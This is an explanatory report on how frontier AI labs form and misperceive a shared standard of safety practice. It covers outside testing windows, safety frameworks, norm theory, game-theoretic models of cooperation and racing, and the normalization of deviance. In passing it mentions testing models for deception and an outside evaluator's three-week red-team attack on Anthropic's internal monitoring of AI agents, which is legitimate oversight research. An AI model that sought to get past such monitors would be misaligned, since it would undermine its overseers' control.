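# How Frontier AI Labs Form and Misperceive a Shared Standard of Safety Practice

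## What a shared safety standard is and what it means to misperceive one

A shared safety standard is the level of testing, security and disclosure that the companies building the most capable AI models consider responsible. Laws and joint commitments set parts of it. Each company infers the rest by watching the others, and it can misjudge them.

A company about to release a model has to decide how much outside testing to allow first. Extra weeks of testing can delay the launch, so the company may want to know what other developers do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares the flagship models of nine companies, gives a fairly full public answer as of mid-2026. Four of the companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) described outside testing before release. Z.ai replied that it had commissioned none, and the institute found no public account of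 any for xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. It is therefore false that every company does outside testing, but how many don't is unclear because the practice of those last four is unknown.

Frontier labs, also called frontier developers, are companies that build models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. The institute gave these three its highest safety grades, the best of which was a C+. Their competitors include Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) in the United States; DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM) in China; and Mistral in France. The group is small, and some of its members hire the same testers. For example, Apollo Research, which checks models for deception, has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

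A safety framework is a lab's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023. In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve companies that have one. Most of the twelve name capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and commit to safeguards tied to those thresholds.

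### Written, practised and expected standards

The word "standard" can mean three things, and they can differ. The written standard is the duties set out in laws, joint commitments and the labs' published policies. The practised standard is what labs do, whether or not anyone has written it down. The expected standard is what labs think a responsible lab ought to do, and would criticise another lab for not doing.

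The labs' policies are loosely worded on outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three of them. Anthropic's provides for evaluations "by external parties as appropriate", OpenAI's for independent evaluation "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind's for external evaluations "as appropriate". The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is stricter. It requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is demonstrably comparable to a safe one or they cannot find an evaluator after reasonable effort. The Code also treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most such evaluations, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen).

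A lab that concludes from the written standard that outside testers normally get four weeks has read the standard correctly but is wrong about practice. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any tester had to GPT-5.5 was between two and three weeks, and Google DeepMind gave the same answer for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, according to a list that miclchen had an AI model compile and then spot-checked. But xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4 in its survey answers to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

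The same lab could now overcorrect and take the short windows as proof that no other lab thinks longer ones matter. That would be a mistake about the expected standard, and there is some evidence against it. Anthropic described one of its own arrangements, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, as "fairly short notice". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives independent evaluation "a critical role in strengthening the safety ecosystem". But such statements are easy to make, so they are better evidence of what a lab wants others to think it expects than of what it would hold a rival to.

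### When a shared practice is a norm

Labs could all do the same thing for unrelated reasons. What makes a practice a norm, on the account of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, is that people follow it because of what they expect of one another. Take the rule "let outsiders test a model before you release it". It is a social norm among labs if enough of them know that the rule exists and applies to releases like theirs, and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

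- an empirical expectation: the lab believes that enough other labs follow the rule;
- a normative expectation: the lab believes that enough other labs expect it to follow the rule, and perhaps that they would prefer it to and might punish a breach.

Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for situations in which interests partly conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. Safety testing seems to fit, because a lab that skips it releases its model sooner, but all labs suffer if a bad release ruins public trust.

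Under this definition, a norm can exist while nobody follows it, because the labs that would follow it under the right conditions may each believe that those conditions do not hold. The labs also do not need to agree on what counts as "enough", since each has its own threshold and acts on its own belief about whether the others have reached it. Mistaken beliefs therefore matter much more for norms than for habits or laws.

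A habit, unlike a norm, doesn't depend on expectations about others. Bicchieri's example is tooth-brushing, which people keep up whether or not others do. A lab that runs a test because the test catches faults in its product is also following a habit. We can tell a norm from a habit by asking whether the lab would continue if it learned that its rivals had stopped. A law differs from a norm because it is codified and carries formal penalties. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, whatever they think their rivals are doing.

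Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a common practice is a norm. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all let the US Commerce Department test their models before release, under an arrangement with no legal basis. The companies might be following a norm, or each might have decided separately to stay on good terms with the government.

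Researchers inside at least one lab have said that safety practice depends on what developers expect of their competitors. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), written by the company's policy researchers, argues that developers are more likely to take precautions "if they are confident their competitors will do the same". It also recommends promoting accurate beliefs about the chances of cooperation and making shared safety concerns common knowledge, so that everyone knows of them, knows that the others know, and so on. The paper offers no measurements of how companies behave, but it describes conditional cooperation, which means keeping a burdensome practice only if one believes that enough others keep it.

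That confidence is easily misplaced when the behaviour is private. Bicchieri points out that people then judge compliance by its visible consequences. Where a norm forbids premarital sex, neighbours see few teenage pregnancies and conclude that people follow the norm, though the cause may be contraception. Much of a lab's safety work is also private, so a lab that sees its rivals go a year without accidents can't tell from that whether they tested thoroughly or were lucky.

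### The size of an error, and errors about content

Let *s* be the true share of a lab's rivals that keep some practice, and *b* the share that the lab believes keep it. Its misperception is

*e* = *b* − *s*.

When *e* is positive, the lab thinks its rivals are more careful than they are, and when *e* is negative, it thinks they are less careful than they are. The same formula applies to opinions, with *s* as the share of rivals that think the practice should be kept.

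Google DeepMind has eight rivals in the 2026 index. Three of them described outside testing, one reported none, and four didn't say, so *s* is between 3/8 and 7/8. If an executive at Google DeepMind believes that all eight use outside testing, then *b* = 1 and *e* is between 0.125 and 0.625, which is positive but of unknown size. If the executive guesses that half of them do, *e* is between −0.375 and 0.125, and because of the missing data, no outsider could tell whether the guess is too high or too low.

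*Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) reviews 81 papers, mostly in economics, on what people believe about other people. It counts a belief as mistaken only where someone has also measured the truth, and it treats answers within half a standard deviation of the truth as correct. Even with that margin, more than half of the respondents were correct for only a fifth of the beliefs examined. The respondents were mostly voters, students, parents and taxpayers, with a few groups of managers. A lab's staff might do better, since they follow a handful of competitors as part of their work.

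They would have to keep up, because *s* changes. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute had survey answers from xAI and Z.ai reporting outside tests, but found no mention of any for Meta's Llama 4. By mid-2026 Meta named eight outside organisations, xAI's documentation specified none, and Z.ai said it had commissioned none. A lab's estimate of *s* could therefore have been right in November and wrong by July, even if the lab had misread nothing.

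The formula also leaves out which rivals keep the practice. A lab may know how many do but be wrong about which ones, and it probably cares more about what its closest competitor does than about what the ninth-placed company does.

Observers outside the labs have made similar mistakes. A blog post, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, reported that many people in AI safety believed METR had regular access to models before release. But METR had evaluated GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and, as far as the blogger could find, had received no special access since. The post includes no survey, so it is evidence that some people held this mistaken belief but weak evidence of how common it was.

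A lab can also be right about how many rivals follow a practice but wrong about what it involves. "External testing", for example, can refer to different practices. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, sorts outside assessments by purpose. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders check how the lab carried out its own evaluations and whether its conclusions follow. In a robustness assessment, they test the model with methods they choose themselves. In a supplementary assessment, they provide skills or staff the lab lacks.

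The value of *s* depends heavily on the definition. If any outside team probing the model is enough, four of the nine companies in the 2026 index qualify. If outsiders must review the lab's own safety evaluations, the Future of Life Institute found none that qualify. The timing of the tests also matters. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished after the model was in broad use inside the company, while Meta reported that its tests finished before broad internal use. The testers' independence matters too, since OpenAI's list of testers for GPT-5 included a team from Microsoft, its largest investor.

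External testing also varies in depth. Most outside evaluators have worked through an external interface, sending prompts to a version of the model, as Charnock and colleagues describe. In March 2026, however, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents. This was an early case of an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's. A lab that sets out to match "the external testing that others do" could copy any of these forms of testing and believe it had met the standard.

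### Pluralistic ignorance and false consensus

In social psychology, pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. For example, most labs might want to give testers four weeks, but each thinks the others would refuse, so they all give one. False consensus is overestimating how many others act or think as you do. For example, a lab that commissions outside tests for every release might wrongly assume that nearly all its rivals do too.

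The standard illustration of pluralistic ignorance comes from Oregon in the early 1970s. Every landlord interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only 50% of other landlords would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) treats this as a typical case. In the notation above, *s* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, so *e* = −0.5. The landlords may have overstated their own willingness, in which case the true *s* was lower and the error smaller. Bicchieri uses a narrower definition, in which people also act in public against their private views. Each person then takes the others' behavior as sincere, which sustains the mistake.

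People underrate how widely others share their view in one pattern and overrate it in the other. A lab could make both errors at once, assuming that rivals test as much as it does and also that it is alone in wishing everyone tested more. Bursztyn and Yang found that people's own attitudes correlate strongly with their beliefs about others' attitudes, which is what false consensus would produce. But the correlation alone does not prove a mistake, because if labs resemble one another, a lab's own practice is reasonable evidence about the rest.

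### Whose belief is the lab's belief

So far *b* has stood for the belief of a company, but people within a company may disagree. The chief executive may think that rivals barely test, while the safety staff may think otherwise because they have dealt with the same outside testers as their counterparts at other companies. The company's published policy may contain a sentence about competitors that lawyers settled a year ago. Averaging these three into a single *b* would not represent what anyone at the company believes.

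Bicchieri draws on an older philosophical idea that believing something means being disposed to act on it when the occasion arises, even if one has never put it into words. A habitually truthful person, asked whether they would still tell the truth in a world where everyone lied, may discover that their honesty depended on a belief about others. Similarly, one can ask whether a lab's release decision would change if it learned that its rivals had dropped outside testing. If it would, the belief that matters is the one held by whoever makes that decision.

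Outsiders cannot always tell who has the final say at a lab. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. While that power exists, executives can overrule the group and act on their own beliefs about competitors. The institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. Safety staff still affect what reaches the people in charge, so staff beliefs are worth measuring as an influence on the lab's belief, but not as a substitute for it.

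Policy documents warrant more caution as evidence of what labs do. The institute calls the stated commitments of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". A lab's stated view of its rivals warrants at least as much doubt, because the lab can use the claim that others are careless as an excuse to relax its own rules.

All this limits what anyone can find out. Anyone can read the written standard. System cards (the reports that labs publish alongside their models), company surveys and outside assessors reveal part of the practised standard, mostly at labs that choose to answer; five of the nine companies replied to the institute's 2026 survey. The expected standard becomes visible when labs criticise one another and when researchers ask employees for their opinions. There is almost no direct evidence of *b*. Policy clauses and executives' remarks about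 competitors show the version a lab is willing to publish, staff surveys show what individuals believe, and experiments show how mistaken beliefs change the behaviour of people or AI models that are not running a lab.

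## Theory: how a standard takes hold and how wrong beliefs can undo it

Organisations in the same line of work tend to become more alike, even while each tries to change in its own way. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), a reprint of a 1983 sociology article, attributes this to three pressures: coercion, imitation and professional training.

Coercion comes from governments, as with the Illinois auditing law, and from others whose approval an organisation needs. Imitation is a common response to uncertainty, since an organisation that doesn't know what works can copy one that seems to know. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because of safety and security concerns, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington tried something similar with their Grover models. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) mention the two releases together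 in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* but don't say that one team copied the other, so this is only a possible case of imitation. Professional training makes organisations alike because people take the methods they have learned to each new employer or client. Apollo Research, for example, could bring the same idea of a proper deception test to every lab that hires it.

Mistaken beliefs about rivals do the most damage where practice spreads by imitation. A law binds a lab whatever the lab believes about its rivals, and a well-trained evaluator will probably ask for a decent test at any lab. But a lab that imitates can copy only what it sees, and published documents are easier to see than testing. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, Powell's interest in the subject began with seeing colourfully dressed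 students dash into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes. Labs might likewise adopt similar safety frameworks while differing in what they do.

### A threshold example

The three pressures explain why practices converge, but not why a practice that everyone would accept can still collapse. A small model of conditional cooperation can show this. Suppose six labs each decide, before a release, whether to give outside testers four weeks. For any one lab, let *q* be the share of its five rivals that do so, and let the gain from keeping the practice, compared with dropping it, be

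5*q* − 3.

The numbers are invented. The 3 stands for the lab's loss from the delay, and the 5*q* stands for the benefit of matching careful rivals, for instance because customers and regulators would notice the one lab that skipped the tests. The gain is zero at *q* = 0.6, or three rivals out of five, so the lab is better off keeping the practice above that threshold and dropping it below.

If each lab trusted the others to keep the practice, all six would keep it and each would gain 2. But suppose each believes that only two of its five rivals will keep it. Each then expects to lose 1 by keeping it, so all six drop it. Each lab then sees that none of its rivals gives testers four weeks, which seems to confirm its pessimism.

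In the notation for misperception, where *e* = *b* − *s*, all the rivals were willing (*s* = 1) and each lab believed that two in five were (*b* = 0.4), so *e* = −0.6. Once the labs have noticed that nobody keeps the practice, a researcher who compared their beliefs about practice with what labs do would find no error. The labs would still be wrong about what rivals would do if they expected others to keep the practice too, and a researcher would have to ask about that separately.

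A single lab can determine whether the practice spreads or disappears. Suppose each lab reacts to what it saw its rivals do last time. If four of the six labs kept the practice, the other two each saw four careful rivals and gain 1 by joining. The four each saw three and have no reason to change, so soon all six keep it. If only three labs kept it, each of those saw two careful rivals and drops out, and the practice disappears.

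Telling one lab the truth in private may not help. Suppose Lab 1 learns that its five rivals are all willing to keep the practice, but knows that each still expects most of the others to drop it. Lab 1 should predict that they will drop it, and so should drop it too. The labs' willingness has to be common knowledge. A public commitment can come closer to creating common knowledge than a confidential survey can, provided the labs believe the commitment.

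Labs could also have different thresholds, in which case one lab's mistaken belief can stop a practice from spreading. Suppose Lab 1 follows the practice regardless of what its rivals do, Lab 2 follows it if at least one rival does, Lab 3 if at least two do, and so on up to Lab 6, which needs all five. If the labs have accurate beliefs about each other, the practice spreads from Lab 1 to all six. But if Lab 2 wrongly dismisses Lab 1's testing as publicity, it doesn't adopt the practice. Lab 3 then sees only one rival following it, so it doesn't adopt it either, and neither do the remaining labs, which have higher thresholds.

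### Assurance game or prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists call the situation with the 5*q* − 3 gain an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each player prefers to cooperate if the others will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by dropping the practice whatever the others do, although all are better off if everyone keeps it than if everyone drops it. Suppose each lab gets 3 if all six keep the practice and 0 if all drop it, but a lab that drops it while the other five keep it gets 4. A gain of 2*q* − 3 fits those payoffs.

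| Rivals (out of five) that keep the practice | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from keeping it, assurance game | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gain from keeping it, prisoner's dilemma | −3 | −2.6 | −2.2 | −1.8 | −1.4 | −1 |

In the assurance game, a lab that corrects its estimate of careful rivals from two to five keeps the practice instead of dropping it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same correction reduces the loss from 2.2 to 1, but the lab still drops the practice.

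Safety practice might fall short because labs misread each other, or because they read each other correctly but have poor incentives. One way to test which explanation is right is to give labs credible evidence that rivals follow a practice, or would follow it if others did. This should lead more labs to follow the practice if misreading is the problem, but should change nothing if the problem is incentives. In that case, only a change in the payoffs (from a law, a liability rule or more demanding customers) will help.

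Asking a lab whether it would keep a practice if its rivals did is a weak version of the test. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rivals to keep the practice, so it has a reason to say yes. The same doubt applies to policies with clauses that depend on what competitors do, such as Anthropic's.

Labs may also face different payoffs. If three of the six would drop the practice whatever happened, each of the other three would have at most two rivals that keep it. Its belief that only two of five rivals will keep the practice would then be accurate, and correcting beliefs would not save the standard, even though half the labs are in an assurance game.

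Labs also release models repeatedly, so if one lab cuts its testing today, its rivals may cut theirs next time. Askell and colleagues point out that this threat can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt, in which case beliefs about rivals matter again. The threat works only if rivals can see that a lab has cut its testing, and they often can't.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

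Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI, wrote the paper behind the company's 2019 call for cooperation on safety. They describe two companies, each of which can develop its systems responsibly or not. Let *p* be the probability that one company gives to the other's cooperating. Write *A* for its payoff if both cooperate, *B* if it cooperates alone, *C* if only the other does, and *D* if neither does. It should cooperate when

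*pA* + (1 − *p*)*B* > *pC* + (1 − *p*)*D*.

If *A* is greater than *C* and *D* is greater than *B*, this rearranges to

*p* > (*D* − *B*) / [(*A* − *C*) + (*D* − *B*)].

In the six-lab example, a lab gains 2 by keeping the practice when all its rivals do (*A* − *C* = 2) and loses 3 when none do (*D* − *B* = 3), so the threshold is again 3/5. In a prisoner's dilemma, *C* is greater than *A*, so a lab does better by dropping the practice however much it trusts its rivals to keep it.

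Five factors make the condition easier to meet. The examples of solder and connectors come from OpenAI's summary of the paper.

- High trust: *p* is high.
- Shared upside: *A* is high, because both companies gain a lot from safe development.
- Low exposure: *B* is not too bad. When the European Union required lead-free solder in electronics, a manufacturer that complied had little to fear from one that didn't, since the other could not sell there.
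- Low advantage: *C* is low. A company that departs from the USB standard gets a connector that fits hardly anything.
- Shared downside: *D* is low, for instance because a disaster would ruin public trust in the whole industry.

Trust and incentives can partly substitute for each other. Suppose a liability rule makes dropping the four-week practice cost a lab an extra 1.5. The gain from keeping it becomes 5*q* − 1.5, so the threshold falls to 0.3. Labs that still wrongly believe that only two in five rivals will keep the practice now keep it too, so their mistake no longer does any harm.

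Askell and colleagues think that ordinary incentives for safety are weaker in AI than in most industries. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster could cause more damage than the company could pay for. Drug companies, they say, also gain from reaching the market early but don't race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulation, liability and the market make them bear more of the cost of a failure. Their argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They concede that it may not, since late entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes and use its research.

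The paper recommends four strategies: promoting accurate beliefs, joint research, opening development to oversight, and rewarding high standards of safety. The misconceptions it seeks to correct include the beliefs that companies can safely ignore the risks and that their interests conflict more than they do. It also supports spreading accurate information about what others already believe, because this makes expectations more stable. It cites the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, whose many signatories committed to avoiding an arms race.

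The paper argues that a company that visibly trusts another gives it a reason to trust in return, while a company that loses trust can set off a wider decline in trust. A little forgiveness therefore helps keep one misread action from starting such a decline. But the model assumes that each company perfectly understands what the other does and says, which the paper lists as a shortcoming. The paper thus gives a good reason for correcting wrong beliefs in an assurance game, but no evidence that AI companies are in one or that their beliefs are wrong.

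### When more information makes a race worse

Correcting beliefs means giving labs more information about one another, and this can backfire. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its system works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

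The model has three cases, which differ in what teams know about capability. When no team knows any capability, including its own, each weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly greater risk of disaster if it wins. With two teams, enmity 1 and µ = 2, both choose full safety. When each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability, so only weak teams take large risks. When every team's capability is known to all, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader 0.2 ahead runs an 80% risk of disaster.

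Averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns. Openness is less safe than private knowledge only in the left-hand column, and becomes safer when there is less enmity and capability matters less relative to cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder trust, which would be a problem if the teams needed an agreement.

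In their race, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption for two competing states. In its model, a lead improves a state's odds more when the race is more decisive, which is measured by a parameter *m*. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 52% of the time at *m* = 1 and about 65% at *m* = 6. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

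In this version, public knowledge of capabilities leads states to compete less when they discover they are far apart and to cut safety sharply when they discover they are close. In the paper's main example, with high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below. Below 6, luck plays a larger part, so a small sacrifice of safety gains less and even close rivals stop making it. It is an open question whether AI development is decisive enough to put *m* above 6. A race is less decisive if a lab can overtake a rival through a lucky research idea than if it can win only with more computing power.

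Emery-Xu and colleagues also illustrate the effects of a mistaken belief about a rival. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. By 1961, when the United States learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Yet the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. The false belief may have started the build-up, but the build-up continued after the belief was corrected, so incentives must have played a part too. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their model, so it supports the model less than a test would.

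Neither model covers misperceptions of safety practice. In both, what competitors know about capability varies, but each infers the other's safety choice from the incentives of the race, so nobody is mistaken about a rival's strategy. A result about revealing how capable a lab's next AI model is therefore does not apply to revealing how long the lab tested it. The two kinds of disclosure can overlap, though, because a detailed report of a dangerous-capability test also shows rivals what the AI model can do.

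Research on nuclear weapons offers a closer parallel. Kaplow's *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions* (2022) argues that states comply with such institutions only as long as others do, and are often unsure whether others are complying. An institution's track record helps resolve that uncertainty. A lab deciding whether to keep a safety practice also needs information about others' conduct.

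### How a norm spreads by imitation

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) directly models the conduct of 100 AI researchers in groups, such as laboratories, of up to 20. Each researcher either gives something up to follow a proposed ethical norm or ignores it. If too few members of a group follow the norm, everyone in the group may lose part of what they have; otherwise, the group is safe. From time to time, a researcher compares payoffs with a random colleague and is more likely to copy one who is doing better. With the paper's settings, a researcher copies a colleague whose payoff is 0.1 higher about 62% of the time.

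Suppose a group of six succeeds only if at least three members follow the norm. Everyone starts with 1, following the norm lowers a member's payoff by 0.1, and failure lowers everyone's payoff by 0.5 on average. If the group succeeds, followers end with 0.9 and the rest with 1. If it fails, followers end with 0.4 and the rest with 0.5. Members who ignore the norm therefore always end with 0.1 more than followers in the same group, and following it benefits only a member who tips the group into success. Joining exactly two other followers raises a member's payoff from 0.5 to 0.9, while joining four lowers it from 1 to 0.9.

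Learning that rivals are careful can therefore weaken cooperation. In the six-lab example, it gives a lab a stronger reason to be careful too, but here the lab might conclude that it can skip the work. Askell and colleagues note that greater trust reduces the incentive to cooperate in some games. Which case applies probably depends on the practice. A lab can free-ride on a rival's published research into a common weakness, but a rival's tests of its own model do little to make other labs' models safe.

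When LaCroix and Mohseni simulated the process, they got four kinds of outcome:

- nobody follows the norm;
- followers and non-followers could coexist, but the population spends most of its time with nobody following;
- followers and non-followers coexist most of the time;
- everybody follows the norm, which happened rarely.

Cooperation was more likely when groups were small, when it demanded little of members, and when they saw a high risk of failure. Small groups helped because one member's choice is more likely to matter in them. The paper suggests starting with separate commitments that demand little, since people who would accept one rule may refuse a package of ten.

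The small number of frontier labs is encouraging on this account, though the model's groups are made up of individual researchers, not rival companies. The model also assumes that people who say they will cooperate do so, which outsiders can't take for granted with labs. Because successful behavior spreads by imitation, it also matters when people see the results. A lab that skips testing benefits at once from an earlier release, while any harm may come much later, so its rivals could copy the practice before they see the harm.

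LaCroix and Mohseni suggest that overstating the consequences of failure may do less harm than understating them, because people respond to perceived risk. But overstating them would conflict with a strategy of promoting accurate beliefs. A lab that caught others exaggerating would have less reason to believe them later, including when they said they were keeping their commitments.

### How a standard can sink unnoticed

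In all these models somebody decides to cut corners, but a standard can also decline without anyone deciding to lower it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalization of deviance in a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It describes how a practice that breaks a safety norm gradually comes to seem normal because nothing terrible happens.

Engineers had seen and documented erosion in the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets for years. Each flight that came back safely seemed to confirm that the erosion was acceptable. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against flying because of the cold. By then the burden of proof had shifted from NASA, which would once have had to show that a launch was safe, to the engineers, who had to show that it was unsafe. Their superiors overruled them, and the shuttle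 broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. On Vaughan's account, the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI labs and identifies four mechanisms. Pressure to ship makes safety work look like an obstacle. Earlier successes give false assurance. For example, when a model passes its evaluations and causes no visible trouble after release, both the model and the tests seem sound. Divided organisations keep warnings from reaching the people who could act on them. Oversight also loses its independence because the labs largely define and carry out their own evaluations, much as Boeing employees did a large part of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the US aviation regulator.

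A record without accidents can give false assurance. If a testing method leaves a 5% chance of a serious accident with each release, ten releases in a row will still pass without one about 60% of the time. A clean record is some evidence of safety because it rules out very high risks, but it is weak evidence about the rare, severe accidents that safety frameworks are mainly meant to prevent.

AI labs may be especially exposed because they have no mature standard to measure themselves against. Without one, Barkett and colleagues note, industry practice becomes the baseline. Suppose every lab gives outside testers four weeks, then three, then two, and each correctly sees what the others do. The misperception *e* is zero throughout, yet the practised standard has halved. Telling the labs what the others do would not help, because they already know. They would need a fixed point of comparison,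 such as their own earlier practice or a requirement set by someone outside the industry.

The evidence that this is happening in AI is an argument by analogy. Barkett and colleagues examine *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, and find matching conditions in AI development. Such cases can show that the process is possible among competent, well-meaning people and suggest where to look for it, but not how likely it is, because all three ended in disaster and nobody has counted the organisations that worked under the same pressures without an accident. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in five industries, but those studies had set out to apply the concept, so they don't provide that count either.

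Barkett and colleagues acknowledge weak points in the analogy. An engineer can inspect a seal and measure its erosion, while a worrying quirk in an AI model may be hard to tell from normal behaviour. AI labs also employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough while the organisational structures stay the same, but they admit that this is hard to verify. They also concede that "consistency is not proof". Departures of safety researchers and repeated changes to safety frameworks are consistent with drift, but also with organisations learning as they go.

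They propose a way to tell whether labs are learning or their standards are drifting. If labs are learning, changes to their safety frameworks should follow new findings about risk, and should qualify or strengthen the capability thresholds. If standards are drifting, changes should follow competitors' moves, and the wording should become more permissive. Researchers could check this against the frameworks' public revision histories, although a lab can also loosen its practice without changing its written policy.

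## What the labs' published policies show

The revision histories needed for such a check begin in September 2023, when Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR had introduced the idea that year. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. According to METR, these three and thirteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul later that month, and four more have joined since. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* that the signatories without a framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

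Most of the companies that kept their promise to publish a framework did so close to the deadline. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) dates every public version of the frameworks, and seven of the twelve companies published their first between 3 and 17 February 2025. Six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had none when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) wrote *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed, and had no framework either. So only five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index had a framework, and a lab that judged its whole field by the published frameworks would overlook four rivals.

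### Signs of copying

The companies' wording is better evidence that they copied one another than the rush in February 2025, which their common deadline could explain. In March 2025 Anthropic's policy required staff to compile a "Capability Report" arguing that a model was far enough below a danger threshold. Collman, Rogero and Brewer quote the passage in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a critique in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series. OpenAI's revised framework that April included a "Capabilities Report" and a "Safeguards Report", and Anthropic also used the second name. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI thanked unnamed "industry peers" for their insights. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" looks like a blend of Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" and Anthropic's "Capability Thresholds".

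Shared wording doesn't always show who borrowed from whom. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 and OpenAI's of April 2025 both assign a top risk tier to models that could help an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat". But OpenAI had published the first version of its framework before Microsoft had one. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, wrote in July 2024 of a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling". Anthropic's policy of May 2025 has nearly the same phrase. Either company could have taken it from the other, or both from a third source.

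Advisers may also spread wording between labs, as the theory of professional training predicts. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which assesses labs' risk management, and disclose that it helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework.

Some clauses did not spread to other labs. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause training. Of the five labs whose policies Collman and colleagues reviewed, only Anthropic had made this promise, and it later removed the clause. The removal is consistent with conditional cooperation, under which a practice tends to disappear if nobody else adopts it, but Anthropic may have had other reasons.

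### The same words for different duties

METR's December 2025 comparison of the twelve frameworks covers nine elements. All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. All but the South Korean company Naver describe security for model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Nine set capability thresholds, nine say when they will test, and nine give conditions for holding back a release. Eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full capability during tests, for instance by training it not to refuse dangerous requests.

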